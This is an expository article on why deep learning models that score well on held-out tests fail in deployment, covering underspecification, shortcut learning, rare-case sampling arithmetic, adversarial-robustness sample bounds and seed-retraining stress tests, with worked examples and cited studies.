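# Small training sets and underspecified training pipelines as causes of deep learning failures in deployment

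## How a model can pass its test and fail in use

Deep learning builds software from examples. Engineers start with a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, and a computer gradually changes the weights until the formula's outputs match the examples. People use these models to read medical scans, steer vehicles and decide who gets a loan. Many models score very well in tests but fail in use, sometimes on kinds of cases that were rare among the examples, and sometimes because conditions have changed, as when a hospital buys a new camera. One explanation is that the sample may be too small to contain the cases that matter. Another is that the training and testing procedure may not determine which of many different models it produces, a condition researchers call underspecification.

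### Training and the held-out test

In supervised learning, each example pairs an input x, such as a photograph of a mole, with its correct label y, such as "benign" or "melanoma". Training produces a predictor f, a function that takes an input and returns a guess at its label. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) uses "pipeline" to mean the full procedure that produces a predictor. A training pipeline includes data preparation, the network's architecture, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), various settings, validation, and the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Each run produces one predictor, and a run with a new seed usually produces a somewhat different one.

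A large network can memorise its examples, so its score on them means little. Engineers therefore set aside a random part of the data, keep it out of training, and score the predictor on it afterwards. This is the held-out test. What may one conclude from the score? Call the source of the data P, the training distribution, and imagine drawing cases from it without end. The expected error of f is then

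R_P(f) = the average loss of f over all cases (x, y) drawn from P,

where the loss might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Nobody can compute this number, because nobody has all of P, but the held-out score estimates it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the conditions for a good estimate: the test cases played no part in building f, they are independent draws from P, and there are enough of them. With 10,000 test cases and a true error of 5%, the standard error of the estimate is only about 0.2 percentage points.

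That is a real guarantee, but only about the average. Suppose that one case in 10,000 belongs to some rare type and that f gets every such case wrong. These mistakes add 0.01 percentage points to R_P(f), which is too little to detect with a 10,000-case test. The test will contain about one case of this type, and more than a third of the time it will contain none. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a model need only be roughly right on the inputs that carry most of the probability to score well on average.

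The guarantee also covers only data drawn from P. When the data met in use differ from the training data (a distribution shift), the held-out score is still a sound estimate of R_P(f), but users need to know how the model performs on the new data. Medical researchers guard against this problem with external validation, which tests the finished model on data from a site, period or population that supplied none of its training data.

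### Many predictors with the same score

The near-optimal set, also known as the Rashomon set, contains every predictor a pipeline could return whose held-out error is within some small tolerance ε of the best. A pipeline is underspecified when this set contains many distinct predictors. Their held-out scores are nearly the same, so engineers have no reason, based on the score, to prefer another predictor to the one they happen to get.

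For example, suppose a model predicts f = w1·x1 + w2·x2 and the true rule is y = 2·x1, so x2 has no bearing on the answer. If x1 and x2 happen to be equal in every training case, the prediction is (w1 + w2)·x1, and any two weights that add up to 2 fit the training data perfectly. They also fit the held-out data perfectly, because the features are equal there too. If x1 = 3 and x2 = 1 in use, the right answer is 6, but only the weights w1 = 2 and w2 = 0 both fit the training data and give that answer.

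| Weights (w1, w2) | Prediction when x1 = x2 = 3 | Prediction when x1 = 3, x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 6 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | 6 | 2 |
| (5, −3) | 6 | 12 |

A single example in which x1 and x2 differ would determine the weights. It adds the equation 3·w1 + w2 = 6, which together with w1 + w2 = 2 leaves only (2, 0). Further examples with x1 = x2 would not narrow the choice, however many were added. In causal modelling, *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest test that decides between two candidates in this way.

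Averaging the candidates may not solve the problem, because the average of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), which is still wrong. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) makes the same objection for real networks, where an averaged model can behave better than a typical member of the group but worse than the best one.

In this example x1 is a core feature, which still predicts the label when conditions change, and x2 is a shortcut, which predicts the label in the training data but not in deployment. Many photographs contain such pairs. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of cars that mostly appear in cities and birds that mostly appear in nature, so that a model can label the picture from either the object or the background. Choosing the object requires knowledge of the task, because the pictures don't show which feature is right. The right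 choice also varies between tasks. Shape should usually take priority over texture in recognising objects, but the opposite preference can be sensible in segmenting medical images. Real features seldom agree perfectly, but they only need to agree often enough that relying on the wrong one worsens performance by less than ε.

### Three causes of failure

The simplest cause is a lack of examples. If a disease never occurs in the training set, no predictor can learn it from that set. A lack of examples can also cause underspecification. Suppose two features, x1 and x2, differ in one case out of 10,000. About nine in ten training sets of 1,000 cases will then contain no case where they differ, so the data won't determine how much weight each feature should get. A much larger sample from the same source would fix this. But if the features never differ at the source, the pipeline stays underspecified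 however large the sample is, until someone adds different data or an explicit constraint. Geirhos and colleagues observe that very large data sets still contain many shortcuts, which suggests that underspecification of this second kind is common.

In a structural failure, the best predictor for the training distribution is wrong for deployment, so even a pipeline that works perfectly returns a bad model. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports the standard example, a test of a network approved as a medical device in Europe. The test used 130 skin lesions, 107 of them benign moles and 23 melanomas, each imaged with and without the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. The network correctly cleared 84.1% of the benign moles without ink but only 45.8% with it, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. The paper suggests that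 ink was more frequent in the melanoma images of the training set, which held over 120,000 pictures. If doctors tend to mark the lesions that worry them, ink does help predict melanoma in such a collection, and the predictor with the lowest R_P(f) will use it. More pictures from the same clinics would show the same association.

In the preprint of the underspecification paper, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) propose retraining as a way to tell structural failure from underspecification. If the failure is structural, the pipeline steers every run towards the same bad solution, so identically trained predictors should share the defect. If the pipeline is underspecified, predictors that score alike on held-out data should differ in the behaviour at issue, some having the defect badly and others hardly at all. Another sign of underspecification is that one can impose the missing requirement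 without lowering the held-out score, as when one forces w2 to be zero in the example above. By contrast, ruling out a feature that the best predictor for P depends on should reduce held-out accuracy.

Wide differences between retrained copies of a model are good evidence of underspecification, but a defect they all share is weak evidence of structural failure. Teney and colleagues found that new initial weights do not always produce significantly different models, and had to add a training penalty to make the models differ. Geirhos and colleagues showed how architecture can produce a shared defect in a toy experiment. Their training images contained stars, always at the top right or bottom left, and moons, always at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so a network could classify the images equally well by shape, size or location. A standard fully connected network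 learned location, and could only guess when the shapes moved. A convolutional network, whose design makes it largely indifferent to position, could not have taken that shortcut. Retrained copies of the fully connected network might therefore all fail in the same way because of their architecture, even though another rule would have scored equally well in training. For the same reason, changing only the seed will tend to understate how underspecified a pipeline is. The ink study involved one network and no retrained copies, so the case for calling its failure structural rests on the argument about how the images came to have ink in them, not on an observed shared defect.

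### Stress tests

All these distinctions depend on checking required behaviours that the held-out test does not check. An evaluation built to check such a behaviour is called a stress test, and D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds.

A subgroup test breaks the score down by type of case. A model that classifies skin conditions may have a good overall score but do much worse on patients with darker skin. The data can come from P if someone has recorded the groups and each group is large enough to give a stable figure, which is difficult for rare inputs. A shifted test uses data from another distribution, such as eye photographs from a type of camera that was absent from training. It gives direct information about performance with that camera but little about performance with other cameras.

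Matched pairs offer the most control. The tester changes one thing about an input that should not matter, for example by swapping "he" for "she" in a sentence, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the prediction changes. The ink experiment used this method, so it could show that the marker caused the false alarms, rather than some difference between the patients. However, testers must already suspect a feature in order to vary it, and all stress tests share this limitation to some degree. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes underspecification as a gap between the requirements engineers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces, and a stress test can only cover a requirement that somebody has thought to write down.

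### From a puzzle about explanation to an account of failure

The idea is older than deep learning. The statistician Breiman (2001) named it the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same event. His example was predicting an outcome from the best five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting models will usually have an error within 1% of the lowest, yet differ in which variables appear important. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random initial weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. His concern was which model's explanation a scientist should believe when all of them predict equally well.

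Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same person. Their smallest illustration has 100 cases and two yes-or-no features, with a positive label whenever exactly one feature is present. No linear classifier can get more than 75 cases right. Four different classifiers reach 75, but each gets a different 25 wrong, so any two of them disagree on 50. On real records of reoffending from the COMPAS data set, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction from it for more than 17% of individuals, and the choice among such models affected the predictions for 44%.

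Marx and colleagues also prove a limit on this kind of disagreement within the training data. When two yes-or-no predictors disagree, one of them must be wrong, so two predictors with 2% error each can disagree on at most 4% of the cases. Very accurate models therefore agree on nearly all familiar data. The limit does not apply to unfamiliar data, where the same two models might disagree on every case, and later work focuses on such data. Geirhos and colleagues collected cases from vision, language and medicine in which a network had learned a shortcut. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scan, and to base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there.

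D'Amour and colleagues joined the two lines of thought. Shortcuts explain how a model can score well and fail elsewhere, and the Rashomon effect explains why a good score does not prevent this. They added the claim that this is a frequent cause of failure in deployed systems, separate from structural mismatch, and looked for it in realistic pipelines by training copies that differed in little more than the seed. The literature has grown quickly since. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, found 80 papers with multiplicity as a central theme, and Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, study it in fine-tuned language models. They warn anyone who would use agreement between models as a safety check that the models may agree and all be wrong.

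### What it takes to show a cause

A small sample or an underspecified pipeline caused a failure if the failure would not have happened had the sample included the missing cases or the pipeline determined the behaviour in question. A proof can show that, for data satisfying its assumptions, a sample of a given size must leave certain questions open. Repeated training with only the seed changed is a controlled experiment on the pipeline. If the stress-test results change with the seed, the pipeline did not determine that behaviour, but this alone does not show that underspecification caused a particular product to fail.

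Comparing many finished models can show whether those with better test scores also perform better elsewhere, but the models differ in many ways, so researchers cannot tell from the comparison which difference matters. It is an open question whether the account also holds for language models trained with rewards, which learn from a score for their behaviour and not from labelled answers. Interventions test the causal claim most directly, by supplying the missing data or constraint and checking whether the failure goes away, though new data often change more than intended. Records of systems in use document real and sometimes costly failures, but there is usually only one deployed model and no retrained copies to compare it with, so investigators have to infer the cause afterwards.

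## Evidence from mathematics: what a small sample leaves undecided

Anyone who knows roughly how often a type of case occurs can work out, before training begins, how likely the training set is to lack it. If the type has frequency p, each example misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent examples all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

If a type of case makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs, a training set of 10,000 independently drawn examples has about a 37% chance of containing none. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 examples, which will include only three such cases on average.

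A single rare type may not matter much, but there can be many of them. Suppose 1,000 rare types each have a frequency of 1/10,000, so together they make up a tenth of all cases. A sample of 10,000 will lack about 368 of these types, and about 3.7% of cases in deployment will belong to types absent from training. With 100,000 examples, nearly all of these types would appear, but a type that occurs once in a million cases would still have a 90% chance of being absent.

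A network won't necessarily misclassify a type of example that is missing from its training sample. A network trained without green fire engines may well recognise one, having learned from red ones what fire engines look like. But the sample alone doesn't determine the prediction, which will also depend on how the network happens to extend what it has learned.

### Why the average score hides a bad subgroup

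A type of case can also be present in the data but too rare to affect the score. Suppose a subgroup makes up 0.5% of cases, and a model gets half of them wrong, against 5% of cases elsewhere. Compared with a model that errs 5% of the time everywhere, this adds

0.005 × (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.00225,

or 0.225 percentage points, to the total error. In a held-out test of 2,000 cases the standard error at a 5% error rate is about 0.49 points, more than twice as much. It would take about 37,500 test cases for the effect to equal two standard errors. Even then engineers would only see a score of about 5.2%, and would have no particular reason to think it should have been 5%.

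Yet the 2,000-case test does contain the evidence. About ten of its cases belong to the subgroup, and the model will get about five of them wrong. If its true error there were 5%, five or more mistakes in ten would occur about once in 16,000 such tests. Ten cases are enough to expose a failure this bad, provided that someone has recorded which cases belong to the subgroup and thought to score them separately. (Showing that a failure rate is very low takes far more testing.)

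The same arithmetic applies to choosing a model. If engineers compare two candidates on the 2,000-case test and only one handles the subgroup properly, that model's expected advantage is 0.225 points, and chance can easily reverse their ranking. With a tolerance ε of 0.25 points, both belong to the near-optimal set.

### An epidemic that early data cannot forecast

Plentiful and exact data can still leave a question open if they all come from the same conditions. D'Amour and colleagues show this with a standard model of an epidemic in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The model divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered. The number of infected people changes at the rate

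dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D,

where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days for which they stay infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S ≈ N and the equation becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)·I.

Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early counts determine only this difference. Take one disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10, and another with β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both grow at 0.2 per day, which means that infections double about every three and a half days. They part company later. Infections peak when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/(βD), and following the equations up to that point gives

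peak share infected = 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD).

βD is 3 for the first disease, which infects about 30% of the population at its peak, and 1.4 for the second, which infects about 4.5%. In a city of a million people, about 300,000 people would be infected at once at the first peak and 45,000 at the second.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the epidemic model itself, then fitted β and D to the early counts by gradient descent, which adjusts a model step by step to reduce its error. Changing only the initial guess for D gave widely different forecasts. Two of the parameter pairs fitted the observed data identically but gave peaks orders of magnitude apart. Because the data came from the model, a wrong model could not have caused these differences.

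More counts from the same early weeks would only make the estimate of 0.2 more precise. Later counts would distinguish the two diseases, because their growth rates are 0.17 and 0.13 once the susceptible share has dropped to 90%. A clinical study of how long patients stay infectious would also distinguish them, because if D is 10, then β must be 0.3. Forecasters use such outside information, taking D from studies of the virus in patients and β from data on how often people meet.

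### Two networks with equal error and different mistakes

The epidemic model has two unknowns. A neural network may have more weights than training examples, and then many settings of the weights fit all the examples exactly. D'Amour and colleagues analyse a simplified network of this kind, called a random-feature model:

f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx).

The matrix W holds the weights of the first layer, which are random and stay fixed during training. The function σ is simple and nonlinear, and θ holds the weights of the second layer, which training adjusts. The true relation between input and output is linear. If the network has more neurons than examples, training returns the θ with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit every example. As the numbers of neurons, examples and inputs grow in fixed proportion, the error follows exact formulas.

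If two such networks are trained on the same data with independent random draws of W, their levels of error on data from the training distribution P are indistinguishable. Yet the two functions are nearly as different from each other (nearly as orthogonal) as that level of error permits. They capture the true relation equally well, but their mistakes are almost unrelated.

The researchers then add the same small vector to every test input. They choose it using the first network's weights, and it is much shorter than a typical input. The first network's error roughly triples, while the second network's hardly changes. Simulations with 80 inputs, averaged over 50 runs, match the formulas.

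An adversary chose this shift to target one particular network's weakest direction, which a new hospital camera will not usually do by chance. The analysis therefore does not estimate how often such failures occur. It does prove that every network this procedure returns has its own weak direction, and that no test on P, however large, could reveal which of the two networks a given shift would hurt.

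### Memorising the exceptions

In the random-feature model, which network fails depends on a random draw. Training can also push every network towards the shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) give a proof based on how many examples a model has to memorise, in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*.

In this setting, the label y is +1 or −1. A second attribute a, also +1 or −1, equals y in most examples and is its opposite in the rest. The model receives a core feature, which is y plus noise, and a shortcut feature, which is a plus noise. It also receives N numbers that are pure noise, which it can use to memorise individual examples. When N is large, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular, so adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the model's weights can change its answer on that example and practically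 no other. Each example memorised this way adds about the same amount to the sum of the squared weights.

There are then two simple ways to fit the whole training set. A model that relies on the shortcut gets the majority right and has to memorise only the minority examples. Its squared weights can be as small as

γ1² + γ2·n_min/σ²_noise,

where n_min is the number of minority examples, σ²_noise is the size of the noise vectors and the γs are constants. A model that relies on the core feature treats both groups alike, but the noise in that feature gives it the wrong answer on a fixed fraction of the entire training set, and it has to memorise all of those. Its squared weights are at least

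γ3·n/σ²_noise,

where n is the total number of examples. If the minority is a small enough part of the whole, the first quantity is smaller. Ordinary gradient descent on this kind of problem converges to the solution with the smallest weights, up to scale, so it ends up with the shortcut.

The theorem holds under fairly extreme conditions. The majority must make up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, and the minority must contain at least 100 examples. The noise variance must be at least 1 for the core feature and at most 1/(16 log(100·n_maj)) for the shortcut, where n_maj is the size of the majority. σ²_noise must also be below an upper limit, and N must exceed an unspecified threshold. Under these conditions, with high probability, the model gets at least two-thirds of some group wrong, which is worse than guessing.

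The smallest case that qualifies has 100 minority examples and 200,000 majority examples. In this case, the standard deviation of the noise can be at most about 0.06 for the shortcut and must be at least 1 for the core feature. If it is exactly 1, the core feature has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. A model that relied on the core feature would therefore have to memorise about 32,000 examples, while a model that relied on the shortcut would have to memorise only the 100 minority examples.

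Giving the minority more weight in the training loss has no effect in a large model of this type, because the model can fit every example whatever the weights, and gradient descent still ends at the same solution. Reweighting does work in a model without the noise features, which cannot memorise. The error in every group is then below one quarter, at least when the sample is very large and the shortcut is free of noise.

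With the original proportions, this failure is largely structural, rather than a result of a small sample or underspecification. The shortcut is right 2,000 times out of 2,001, so even an ideal predictor for that distribution should follow it unless the core feature points very strongly the other way. In the numerical case above, that happens in only about 0.3% of minority cases. If engineers decide that the groups matter equally, the best predictor uses the core feature, and the large model fails instead because it can fit the 100 minority examples without learning anything that carries over to the next one. The theorem would still apply to a dataset ten times larger with the same proportions, given a large enough model.

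The pattern also appears under much milder conditions. Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 examples with a 90% majority and a core feature much noisier than the shortcut. The lowest error on the worst group, 28.5%, came from a small model. Large models had a lower average error, but their error on the worst group rose to about 55%. When the groups were equal in size, or when the shortcut carried no information, large models also did best on the worst group. Another task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare. The error on the worst group rose from 25.6% in the narrowest network to over 60% in wide ones.

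*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) tested whether deep networks memorise their exceptions by looking for the parts of large networks that do so. Interfering with certain parts greatly reduced accuracy on minority examples but hardly affected accuracy on the majority, as one would expect if the network had stored the exceptions separately. The memorisation account also explains why discarding majority examples can help, since a model using the core feature would then have fewer examples to memorise.

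### How quickly networks learn shortcuts

The memorisation argument concerns the solution that training eventually reaches. In practice engineers stop after a limited time, so it also matters which feature a network learns first. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, derive the early growth of each feature's influence in a two-layer network. In the first steps of training, the influence on the output grows in proportion to

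- core feature: ‖v_c‖²·n_c/n
- shortcut: ‖v_s‖²·(n_c,s − n_c′,s)/n

Here ‖v_c‖ and ‖v_s‖ are the strengths of the core feature and the shortcut (how large they are in the input), n_c is the number of examples in the class, and n_c,s and n_c′,s are the numbers of examples inside and outside the class that contain the shortcut. Suppose two classes are equal in size and the shortcut occurs in 95% of one and 5% of the other. The fractions are then 0.5 for the core feature and 0.45 for the shortcut. If the features are equally strong, the network learns the core feature slightly faster. If the shortcut is one and a half times as strong, the network learns the shortcut about twice as fast as the core feature.

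*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition of the same form from a different model of the data. The network learns the shortcut faster at first if β^s(2α − 1) > β^c, where β^s and β^c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α reflects how regularly the shortcut accompanies the label. Both conditions depend on the mix of examples in the data set rather than their number, so doubling the data set without changing its mix does not change which feature the network learns faster at first.

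Yang and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on noise. Somewhat later in training, if the minority is small, the core feature's influence on majority examples is at most about √2 times the shortcut's relative noise divided by the core feature's relative noise. If the shortcut's relative noise is a tenth of the core feature's, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 to an output whose target is 1. These results cover only the early period of training, when the network still behaves almost like a linear model.

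In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow a two-layer network for much longer. In their task, the label depends on whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, differ. Neither input alone carries any information about the label, so the network has to learn the combination. A third input equals the label except in a fraction λ of cases. The rest of the d inputs are noise. The network trains on fresh examples at every step, so it cannot memorise any.

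At first the weights for both features grow by a similar percentage at each step, but the shortcut also receives a steady push that is larger by a factor of about √d, so it soon dominates. By then the network classifies the majority examples correctly and confidently, and such examples have very little further effect on its weights, so the growth of the core feature almost stops. If λ is small enough (much less than 1/log d), accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d grows, even though the network has seen enough examples that it would have learned the core feature without the shortcut.

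The outcome can change if the minority is a fixed share of the data. The shortcut then stops growing once the network's confidence in it matches its actual reliability, and the remaining mistakes on minority cases allow the core feature to catch up. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof of this, but they see it in simulations and solve simplified equations for a single neuron. In those equations the core feature overtakes the shortcut after a time

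τ = log(√γ / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), with γ = log((1 − λ)/λ),

where w₀ is the initial weight of the core feature and τ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate (the size of each step). With w₀ = 0.01 this gives:

| Minority share λ | Time until the core feature overtakes | Time × minority share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 59 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 404 | 0.4 |

Since every step uses new examples, the second column also measures how much data the network needs, and the third measures how many minority examples it is trained on. Between the first and last rows, the total amount of data rises more than thirtyfold, while the number of minority examples stays within a factor of about three. At least in this simplified case, the network needs a certain number of minority examples, and the majority examples are mostly a by-product of collecting them.

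Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) report experiments consistent with this picture in *Complexity Matters*. They trained small networks on artificial tasks in which they could set the difficulty of each feature. The networks learned the core feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or matched the label more often. Given unlimited fresh examples, they eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut matched the label 99% of the time. With a limited data set, the delay led to poor performance when the shortcut failed. The networks also retained the shortcut after learning the core feature, with separate groups of neurons handling the two.

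Theory also suggests that the training algorithm affects which features a network learns. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), using the whole data set at each step favours shortcuts in the long run, whereas using small random batches favours core features. This need not conflict with LaBonte and Muthukumar, whose network learns the shortcut from random batches, because their batches are very large, which leaves little randomness between steps, and their theorem covers a limited training time. If the result about batches holds in practice, batch size, which engineers usually choose for speed, partly determines how a model behaves when a shortcut fails.

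### How much data robustness takes

All these arguments involve a shortcut that someone could in principle name. A small sample can also leave a model vulnerable to tiny changes spread over the whole input. An input that an attacker has altered in this way to cause a mistake is called an adversarial example. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) calculate how many training examples a model needs to resist such attacks in a simple case.

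Each input consists of d numbers. Inputs from the class y = +1 scatter around a mean vector θ, and those from y = −1 around −θ. The entries of θ are around 1 in size, while the noise in each number has a standard deviation σ of about d^(1/4), so for large d a single number is nearly useless for predicting the class. All d numbers together are so informative that one training example, used directly as the weights of a linear classifier, gives an error of at most 1% with high probability.

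Now let an attacker change every number by up to ε. A rough calculation shows what this does. Suppose the classifier's weights w are the average of n training examples, each multiplied by its label. The correct signal in its output is about d. The attacker can reduce the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. When n is small these weights are mostly noise of size σ/√n, so the attacker can remove about ε·d·σ/√n. The signal survives if this is less than d, which requires

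n > ε²σ² ≈ ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that this number of examples is enough, up to a constant, for any ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. They also prove that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every method has an error close to one half under attack. This is because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of θ. Given that sample, the best prediction for new positive cases is a distribution centred on some vector z, and for negative cases a distribution centred on −z. If no entry of z is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can make the two distributions coincide, leaving nothing to distinguish the classes. The attacker needs only one fixed change for each class and does not have to know the classifier, so the same limit applies if the data happen to shift in this way without an attacker.

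In this model, more examples from the same source solve the problem, but it takes more of them than ordinary accuracy requires. The gap widens with the size of the input. An input with four times as many numbers requires about twice as many examples. Knowledge of the data can replace these extra examples. If every number in the input is exactly +1 or −1, as in a drawing with only black and white pixels, the classifier can first round each number to the nearer of the two values. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough again.

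Experiments on real images gave similar results. Rounding greatly reduced the number of examples needed on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, but made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A network trained on CIFAR-10 to resist attacks fitted its training set completely, but its accuracy on new images was only 47% under attack, compared with about 87% without an attack. On a set of over 600,000 house-number images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than accuracy under attack.

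Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) show in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that adding training data can widen the gap between a model trained to withstand attacks and a standard one, when both are measured on unaltered data. They assume Gaussian data in which each class mean is a distance μ from zero in every input and the noise is σ. If the attacker's strength ε is greater than μ, the gap grows with every added example. If ε is less than μ, the gap first grows and later shrinks to zero. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, the theorem guarantees growth over about the first 6 examples for ε = 0.5 and about the first 24 for ε = 0.95.

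The reason is easiest to see with a single input. An attacker whose strength ε exceeds μ can reverse the average relation between the input and the label, so a model trained against that attacker gains nothing from using the input in the ordinary way. In a small sample, the average may exceed ε by chance, and the robust model then uses the input as the standard model does. This becomes rare in larger samples, so the two models diverge.

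This is consistent with the results of Schmidt and colleagues, who measured error under attack. With the noise level and the limit of 1/4 on ε that Schmidt and colleagues used, the gap in Chen and colleagues' formula grows until the number of examples is of the order of √d, then shrinks. But when the attacker is strong, the two requirements conflict, and no amount of data from the same source will reconcile them. The result concerns linear models and a loss that keeps falling as correct outputs get larger, so it does not directly apply to the error rates of deep networks.

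### More of the same data, or new combinations

The proofs give different answers to the question of whether a larger sample would help. Some of the difference depends on whether the features ever come apart in the source. Suppose that the label equals a core feature x1, that a shortcut x2 has correlation α with it, and that both have variance 1. Train a linear model with a penalty of λ times the sum of its squared weights, a common way of keeping weights small. Even with unlimited data, the weight on the shortcut is

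w2 = αλ / ((1 + λ)² − α²).

| Penalty λ | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

If the two features sometimes differ, the shortcut's weight approaches zero as the penalty shrinks, but the penalty must be much smaller at a correlation of 0.99 than at 0.9. If they never differ, the model splits the weight equally between them.

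Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study the same effect with many inputs. They prove, for data with enough examples per input and some further conditions, that the penalty with the lowest held-out loss lies in a range where the model relies on the shortcut and larger penalties increase that reliance. Engineers who tune the penalty by held-out score, as is usual, therefore accept some reliance on the shortcut. Removing the penalty doesn't necessarily help, because a very wide random-feature network behaves as if it had one. This built-in penalty is proportional to the number of inputs divided by the number of examples. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, it was about 0.05 for one common type of neuron, enough to produce clear reliance on the shortcut. By the same formula, ten times as many examples would reduce it to about 0.005, a level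 at which Bombari and Mondelli found almost no reliance on the shortcut.

More of the same data helps in the regression model, but it need not help in the setting Sagawa and colleagues analyze. In the regression model, the core feature contains all the information the inputs carry about the label, so the shortcut becomes redundant once the model has estimated the core feature well. In their setting, the core feature is a noisy measurement and the shortcut adds real information about the training distribution, so the shortcut remains useful on that distribution even with a larger sample.

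A larger sample from the same source can supply more of the rare cases that the source contains, and can make noisy estimates more precise, as in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. But it is an inefficient way to collect rare cases. If they make up 0.1% of the data, finding another 1,000 means collecting about a million examples, so searching for them deliberately will usually take less work. If the source never produces a combination, such as an epidemic with few susceptible people left or a picture in which object and background do not match, only a different source or outside knowledge can help.

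How far this applies to real networks is uncertain. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers on how data affect resistance to attack, found broad agreement that robust models need more examples than merely accurate ones, but also found that most of the proofs use simple artificial distributions with unrealistic assumptions. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues holds for every training method, but only for one kind of data. Most of the other theorems also assume a particular training method, often with a first layer that is never trained or a network wider than some unstated threshold. They leave out much of what engineers do, such as training first on a different large data set or stopping early. Such proofs can establish that a mechanism exists and which quantities drive it, but not the values of those quantities for a collection of chest X-rays,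 where nobody can identify the "core feature" in the pixels or knows how noisy it is.

The need for new combinations also grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty yes-or-no properties of an image can combine in 1,048,576 ways, too many to photograph. If each property affects the label separately and linearly, 21 well-chosen examples with exact labels determine the whole rule. If the properties can interact in any way, the label of every missing combination remains undecided. Real tasks lie between these extremes, and how much of the rule a data set determines depends on which interactions the network's architecture and training allow.

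## Evidence from training the same pipeline many times

The proofs show ways a pipeline can leave a model's behaviour undetermined, but not how much that behaviour varies in practice. The most direct way to measure this is to rerun a real pipeline, changing only the random seed or another arbitrary choice, and compare the resulting models. If a behaviour changes with the seed, the pipeline doesn't determine it.

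D'Amour and colleagues turned this into a protocol in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They train a set of models that differ in one small choice and confirm that the held-out scores are nearly equal, which places all the models in the near-optimal set. Then they run stress tests and look for a spread in the results that is large compared with either the spread in held-out scores or the differences between architectures. The spread should also be hard to predict from the held-out score, since otherwise some of the models may simply be worse than others, and it should reflect systematic differences between the models rather than luck in a small set of test cases. They measure predictability with the rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

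### A thousand genetic risk scores

One of their case studies uses a genetic risk score rather than a neural network. The score predicts a trait by adding up the weighted contributions of many genetic variants. Some variants occur together so regularly that they are almost interchangeable as predictors, and geneticists usually group these into clusters and keep one variant from each. The choice hardly matters within the population that supplied the data, just as the division of weight between x1 and x2 did not matter while the two features were equal. In another population, the variants in a cluster may no longer occur together, and a score that relies on a variant with no effect of its own can then lose accuracy.

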